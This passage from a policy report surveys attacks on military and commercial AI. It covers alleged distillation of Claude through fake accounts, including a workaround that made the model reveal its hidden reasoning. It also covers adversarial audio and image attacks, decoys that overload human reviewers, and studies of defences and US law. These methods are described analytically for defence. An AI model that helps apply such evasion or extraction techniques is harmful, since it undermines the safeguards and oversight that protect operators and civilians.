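This case is the closest to military model extraction of those reported here, though it did not involve querying a model. It supports Smith and Ingram's argument that ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical than mathematical attacks on a model. An intruder who steals a development kit can also learn how the software prepares its images, which would help them build a realistic surrogate model.

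#### Distillation of commercial models

In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the answers of another. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese laboratories did it to Claude without permission, using fake accounts and intermediaries. It gives these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
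|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The laboratories obtained Claude's answers and, in several cases, written records of its reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba used these records to train its Qwen models, but doesn't claim that anyone recovered Claude's parameters.

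All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Jayaprakash, reporting for Reuters, presents them as allegations. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, but outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies or how much the answers improved the rival models.

If the account is accurate, it shows how determined attackers respond to defences. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, so a per-user limit would have to be strict to stop it. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also hid Claude's full reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make the model reveal it.

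The campaigns confirm that attackers use queries to copy deployed models that are available online. They give little evidence that an enemy could do the same on a battlefield, where it has no such access.

### Membership inference

None of the cases above involves membership inference against a military model. Such an attack could succeed without leaving a public trace, since an army would run it on a captured copy of the model in its own laboratory.

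The Russian team's use of scraped footage suggests a case where membership inference would be more practical than in the secret-weapon example. Ukraine has the originals of the videos its own units recorded, so if it captured a drone running this software, it could test whether particular videos were in the training set. A positive result for videos that Ukraine had never released would be evidence of a leak.

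Ukraine would still need suitable comparison videos, and it would have to know how the developers had cropped and resized the frames.

### Why reports from war are weak evidence

The reports also reflect the interests of the people who supply them. Ukrainian intelligence wants tighter controls on Western electronics, so it has reason to emphasise AI in Russian weapons. Brave1 has reason to claim that its systems keep up with Russian camouflage. Their statements may still be true, but outside observers need physical evidence or independent records to check them.

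The published videos are a biased sample. If Ukraine releases only successful attacks, every striped truck in the videos will be one that a drone hit, however well the paint works. A fair comparison needs all attacks, including failures, on striped and plain trucks under similar conditions.

Analysts would also need records of many attacks. If drones hit 60 percent of the plain trucks they attack and 45 percent of the striped ones, analysts would need records of about 170 attacks on each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even then, the difference might have another cause, because units that paint their trucks may also carry more jammers or drive at night.

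Even if painted stripes make trucks harder to recognise, they would not explain every miss. Suppose a recogniser misses 30 percent of plain trucks and 50 percent of the same trucks with stripes, and that the stripes never make a truck easier to recognise. Of every 100 striped trucks, it would miss 50, including 30 it would have missed without the stripes. The stripes would therefore cause 40 percent of the misses, and a video of one miss cannot show whether it was among them.

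#### An error that could have looked like an attack

An incident in spring 2026 shows that an AI-assisted error can be serious even without any known enemy action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, circulated during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship.

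Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* (2026) retells CNN's account in more detail. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report. US aircraft were already in the air under the plan to board the ship.

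Officials called off the operation after discovering the chatbot's mistake, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

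Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts that enemies will corrupt military data, and uses the incident to illustrate the risks of mixing intelligence with open sources. But none of the accounts reports that an enemy had tampered with the data or the chatbot, so the incident is evidence only that a false AI output can bring armed forces close to a dangerous mistake.

An attacker could have caused the same error by planting a false cargo document in an open source, and the chatbot's report might have been just as convincing. To tell an attack from a fault in the model, investigators would need the analyst's questions, the documents the chatbot used and the exact version of the model. They could then repeat the query, removing one document at a time. If the error disappeared when they removed a document that proved to be forged, they would have good evidence of an attack.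 Errors that recurred without any false document would point to a fault in the model.

Investigators of a failed drone strike would need similar records, including the original video frames and the version of the recogniser. If the drone destroyed itself in the attack without transmitting its video, those records would be gone.

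## Feasibility studies, expert judgement and official guidance

Because evidence from war is limited, governments also turn to researchers who judge what an enemy could plausibly do to military AI and what would follow. In 2022, RAND reached a reassuring judgement about attempts to hide objects. Two studies from 2026 look at wider consequences, and one is much less reassuring.

### RAND's case that hiding from software is hard

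Zhang and colleagues based their study on a hypothetical operation in which US forces use cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications to look for one valuable enemy asset. People can examine only a small part of the data, so software searches all of it, a fusion system weighs the detections, and analysts check whatever it reports. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset.

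The team concluded that such attacks threaten US military systems less than academic research implies, because the enemy needs to know a great deal, has to deliver the attack physically, and usually has cheaper ways to hide.

The team acknowledges that leaked details gave attackers only minor advantages in its test on everyday pictures, so the test offers little support for the argument about attackers' knowledge. The team still expects a real enemy to struggle, because the enemy would have to collect and label its own pictures to build a good surrogate model.

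The argument about physical delivery is stronger. An enemy outside the network has to change the object itself and cannot choose the angle or distance from which an aircraft films it. In the Jeep trial, printed patches had little effect outdoors even though the attackers knew everything about the detectors. The team also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspects that the people who devised them had picked favourable examples.

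An enemy that can transmit false radar echoes can deceive analysts as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues see no operational sense in sending a faint signal that deceives only the software. But in their hypothetical operation, analysts look only at what the software reports, so deceiving the software is enough to hide the asset from them. Being able to deceive people too is useful, but the choice depends on which method is easier. False echoes are also difficult to produce, because the enemy must track the radar very accurately.

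The team is most confident about radar, where they conclude that, digital attacks aside, recognition software does not appear to add weaknesses that an enemy would exploit in operations. Lemeire and colleagues have since weakened that conclusion by simulating attacks that use carefully placed reflectors, although nobody has shown such an attack on a real radar.

#### The audio comparison

RAND's test of speaker identification is its clearest example of a simple method outperforming a sophisticated one. RAND imagined an enemy that sends unencrypted voice messages, which its own side must still be able to understand. It altered Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers and tested them on a publicly available system.

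| Change to the recording | Average identification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Computed attack | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Sampling rate reduced by 10 percent | 32 |

People could not hear the team's "slow" attack, which reduces the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second).

The comparison is less fair than it looks in the table, because Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed the computed attack to fool software that transcribes speech, whereas this system identified the speaker. Against transcription software, the RAND team confirmed that the attack could succeed every time, with about a minute of computing for each second of sound. They altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that it sounded the same but the software transcribed it as "continue forward". The figure of 70 percent is therefore evidence that an attack made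 for one task carries over poorly to another, but it is only weak evidence of how well an attack designed for speaker identification would do.

Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack, FAKEBOB, which needs only queries to the target system. Its developers reported success rates of 70 to 100 percent when they played the altered audio through the air and 34 to 68 percent when they tried it on other models. But experimenters typically run such tests in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. When the RAND team sent recordings over a small radio, static made even the unaltered ones useless for automatic transcription.

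The simple methods also have drawbacks. A defender can train on recordings with many sampling rates, and a statistical comparison clearly distinguished the slowed, quiet and noisy recordings from the originals. The computed attack was much harder to detect. The team concluded that attacks on speech software could be approaching operational relevance and that relying on such software might add to the risk. Their overall verdict therefore applies better to images and radar than to sound.

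#### What the verdict leaves out

Zhang and colleagues studied only attacks that cause missed detections. They left decoys, which cause false alarms, for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. They point out that a flood of false alarms could take up so much of analysts' time that they had to ignore the software, although each decoy would also give the defender an example for retraining.

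They did not test poisoning either, and excluded intrusions into the network that carries the images. Their conclusion therefore does not apply to an enemy that marks civilian vehicles so the recogniser reports them as tanks, or to hackers who steal a drone's vision software.

The team expects both sides to keep adapting, as the Allies and the Axis did with radio and radar in the Second World War. They estimate that a defender who has noticed an attack needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, then hours to update the software or weeks to train people. How long it takes to notice the attack is much less certain and depends partly on luck. They argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because retraining against a known example is easy. But this argument applies only to one particular pattern, and the enemy can compute another. They also acknowledge that attacks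 that hide something are the hardest to discover.

### When suspicion is enough

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), produced for the UK Foreign Office, used five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure might affect strategic stability. Strategic stability is the condition in which rival states have little reason to start or escalate a war.

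One finding is that vulnerabilities in AI, even if only perceived, undermine the credibility of British defence with both adversaries and allies. Deterrence depends on what adversaries believe, so a government that thinks it can blind British drones may take a risk it would otherwise avoid, and may learn it was wrong only after the fighting has started.

Another finding is that an accidental failure of an AI system can look just like one caused by an attack. Suppose a surveillance system fails ten times a year through ordinary faults and once because of an enemy. With no other evidence, the chance that a given failure was an attack is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If officials in a crisis believe that attacks are ten times as common, they will put the chance at 50 percent and might retaliate for a fault in their own software.

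RAND Europe adds that non-state groups can also acquire these methods, which makes it even harder to identify an attacker. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command and communications systems, an attack meant for the conventional side could accidentally disrupt the nuclear side. Homeland Security Newswire similarly warns that an attacker who poisons data only to mislead a targeting system could also cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

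RAND Europe's findings are best read as a list of ways in which even a rare or failed attack could do serious harm. They come from scenarios, which can show how one event might lead to another but not how often that would happen.

### Old vulnerabilities or new ones

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) reports on a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist. The researchers reviewed public documents, interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington, then wrote future scenarios. Kunertova concludes that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences of an attack change once NATO depends on AI to see, decide and act.

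The experts expected an enemy to blind sensors, spread misinformation that confuses the software, damage undersea cables, or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Their list of the most likely actions did not include computed patches or overlays. They ranked people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, because of phishing, bias and fading skills, followed by data and algorithms, with computing hardware last. The workshop rules kept remarks anonymous, so readers cannot check whose experience this ranking is based on.

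The European Leadership Network disagrees and describes AI-enabled systems as highly vulnerable to cyber attack in ways that traditional military platforms are not. The dispute is partly about what counts as a new kind of vulnerability. Spying, cutting cables and deceiving sensors are much older than AI. But an enemy can change another army's software without breaking into anything, for example by painting stars on its own tanks, and the victim cannot repair the damage by correcting a line of code.

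The difference matters when an army decides what to pay for. In the scenario that Kunertova considers most plausible, disciplined cyber security and reliable power keep the risks manageable. Those measures would protect stored images and model parameters but would not counter a reflector on a launcher or a mark that the enemy painted before anyone took the photograph.

### Where the studies disagree

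| Study | Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Can an enemy hide an object from US recognition software? | Experiments built around an invented operation | Possible, but seldom practical |
| RAND Europe | How could attacks on AI affect stability between states? | Analysis of five scenarios | Even a perceived weakness can harm deterrence |
| Kunertova | How might opponents counter NATO's AI, and would this cause escalation? | Documents, interviews, a workshop and scenarios | Familiar kinds of attack with larger consequences |

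The two RAND studies are mostly compatible. An attack can be impractical even if a rival government believes that it works, and publishing good tests is one way to correct that belief. The studies differ on who benefits. RAND Europe finds that attacks on AI may favour the offence, whereas the 2022 experiments suggest that an enemy trying to hide an object has the harder task. There may be no single answer, because the 2022 team excluded the digital attacks and poisoning that might favour an attacker most.

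Participants in the Washington workshop discussed a mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They thought that a government's response would depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, and that the use of AI would not in itself intensify the conflict. They seem less worried about escalation than RAND Europe, but Kunertova also warns that AI's speed and opacity can lead to unintended escalation, and that people may find it hard to distinguish foreign interference from an ordinary failure.

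Kunertova and RAND Europe differ more in their advice. Kunertova wants NATO to show that it is resilient while keeping its sensitive AI unexplainable to adversaries. RAND Europe wants governments to set clear red lines and open channels of communication with rivals. A state could follow both by keeping its recogniser's design secret and announcing how it would respond to an attack on the recogniser. But hiding the design to prevent evasion makes it harder to persuade a rival that the recogniser is robust, so the state may lose some of the deterrence it would gain by showing test results.

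### What practitioners fear

The available surveys of developers cover companies rather than armies. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which practitioners worried most about model theft and poisoning. But academic researchers had mostly worked on evasion.

Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees and had them draw their systems and where an attacker might strike. Two multinational companies had declined to take part after internal risk assessments. Most interviewees lacked the understanding needed to secure a system in use, and more than a third felt unsure about the subject. Some began by describing evasion and finished by talking about cryptographic keys. Thirteen of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire said performance was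 among their company's goals for AI, but only six named security.

These fears reflect what a company stands to lose. A start-up's model may be its main product, so a stolen copy could ruin it, while a few misread pictures might do it little harm. An army might fear misread pictures more than theft if one missed launcher could destroy a base. The surveys also measure concern rather than how often attacks happen, although Bieringer and colleagues found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems in use.

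Still, the practitioners described whole workflows with several connected parts, which researchers may tend to overlook, since most test one model in isolation. The Atlantic Council's experts likewise listed espionage at suppliers, such as the theft of a drone's vision software, among the most likely attacks.

### Human review as a defence

Starck and colleagues conclude that a human must remain in the loop. This is a good defence against false alarms. If painted stars make a recogniser report a bus as a tank, an analyst who looks at the picture will see that it is a bus.

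In the operation that Zhang and colleagues imagined, analysts check only what the software reports, so nobody looks at a picture in which it has missed the launcher.

Suppose the software searches 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show launchers. It normally reports 90 of these, along with 900 pictures that contain no launcher, so the analysts check 990. If an attack reduces the correct detections to 40, the analysts check 940 pictures, discard the same 900 false alarms, and have no direct sign that anything is wrong. They might notice that they are finding fewer launchers, but that would also happen if the enemy had moved some away.

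To catch misses, people also have to check pictures that the software rejected. After the attack there are 9,060 of these, and 60 show launchers. A random sample of 450 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 60, so spot checks are good at detecting widespread failure. They would still miss most of the hidden launchers, and they protect poorly against a single well-hidden weapon. If the enemy hides only one launcher and it appears in only one picture, the same sample has about a 5 percent chance of including it. Zhang and colleagues recommend teams that can quickly detect and respond to threats to AI systems.

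An enemy can also use decoys to overload the analysts who review the pictures. At 30 seconds each, 990 pictures take just over eight hours. Decoys that caused another 1,800 false alarms would raise this to more than 23 hours, and the analysts would have to hurry or leave some pictures unchecked. Kunertova notes that people under time pressure may rely more heavily on outputs that an enemy has compromised.

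Human review prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship, but the analyst who had passed on the chatbot's false answer was also a human in the loop. A reviewer who can check the original evidence or a different sensor is more likely to catch such an error than one who sees only the software's conclusion.

### Guidance and law

#### Voluntary guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers common names for the attacks, along with known defences and their limits. It is voluntary and does not certify products, so it produces no test results for military systems. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* quotes NIST researchers as writing in 2024 that "available defenses currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". The article adds that an effective defence requires expertise in both cyber security and machine learning,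 which few people have.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It advises organisations to record where data came from, control who can reach it, and use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one pixel of a stored picture produces a different code.

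Like other provenance records, these checks can detect an intruder who alters stored files, but they cannot detect the red stars. The guide is advisory, and organisations do not have to publish whether they follow it.

#### US defence law

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy, goes further. The version for the 2026 budget year became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 2026, to establish a security policy for all its AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* The policy must cover data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds model tampering and data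 leaks to the list, and notes that the policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring.

Section 1513 requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI that the Pentagon buys, covering dangers that include insiders, poisoning and tampering. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Pentagon must then add the framework to its contract rules and its contractor certification scheme, so suppliers would have to comply to win work. This could do more than voluntary guidance to prevent thefts like that of the drone software.

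The framework has to match security measures to the risk and weigh their costs against their benefits, so officials need an estimate of how likely each attack is. Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether an enemy wants to interfere with a particular mission, what it could plausibly do to the software's output, what the attack would cost the enemy, and what a countermeasure would cost the defender. The answers could differ greatly between a drone that an enemy may capture and a server it may never reach.

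Section 1533 calls for a team to assess AI models across the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team and June 2027 for its assessment framework, which must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. So there is no complete framework yet for judging the Pentagon's models, and results for particular weapons would probably be secret anyway.

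Congress has also considered ways to collect evidence of attacks. A House Armed Services Committee draft for fiscal year 2027 includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate bill, as introduced, lists poisoning and compromised supply chains among the problems that can affect AI provided to the Pentagon. Incident reports could support the reviews that RAND Europe recommends after every significant incident. They would include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they would probably undercount successful evasion.

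### Testing under operational conditions

DARPA's SABER programme, in which a red team will attack AI-enabled battlefield systems, is meant to supply evidence that the guidance and feasibility studies lack. According to the programme description republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, much of the earlier work on robustness dealt with natural changes, such as a new environment, rather than an opponent who deliberately looks for weaknesses.

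An operational exercise can test several steps at once. The red team might have to learn something about the recogniser, prepare a physical attack, put it in place in time, and then evade both the software and its operators. The attack would fail if any step failed, so if each of the four steps independently succeeded 70 percent of the time, the whole attack would succeed only 24 percent of the time. Laboratory experiments usually measure only the last step, and only against the model.

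The outcome would still depend on the red team's skill and budget, so a better-equipped enemy might succeed where the team failed. An attack that worked with a captured copy of the model might fail without one. No results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA could release the testing methods and software, as it did with GARD, while keeping the weaknesses of particular systems secret.
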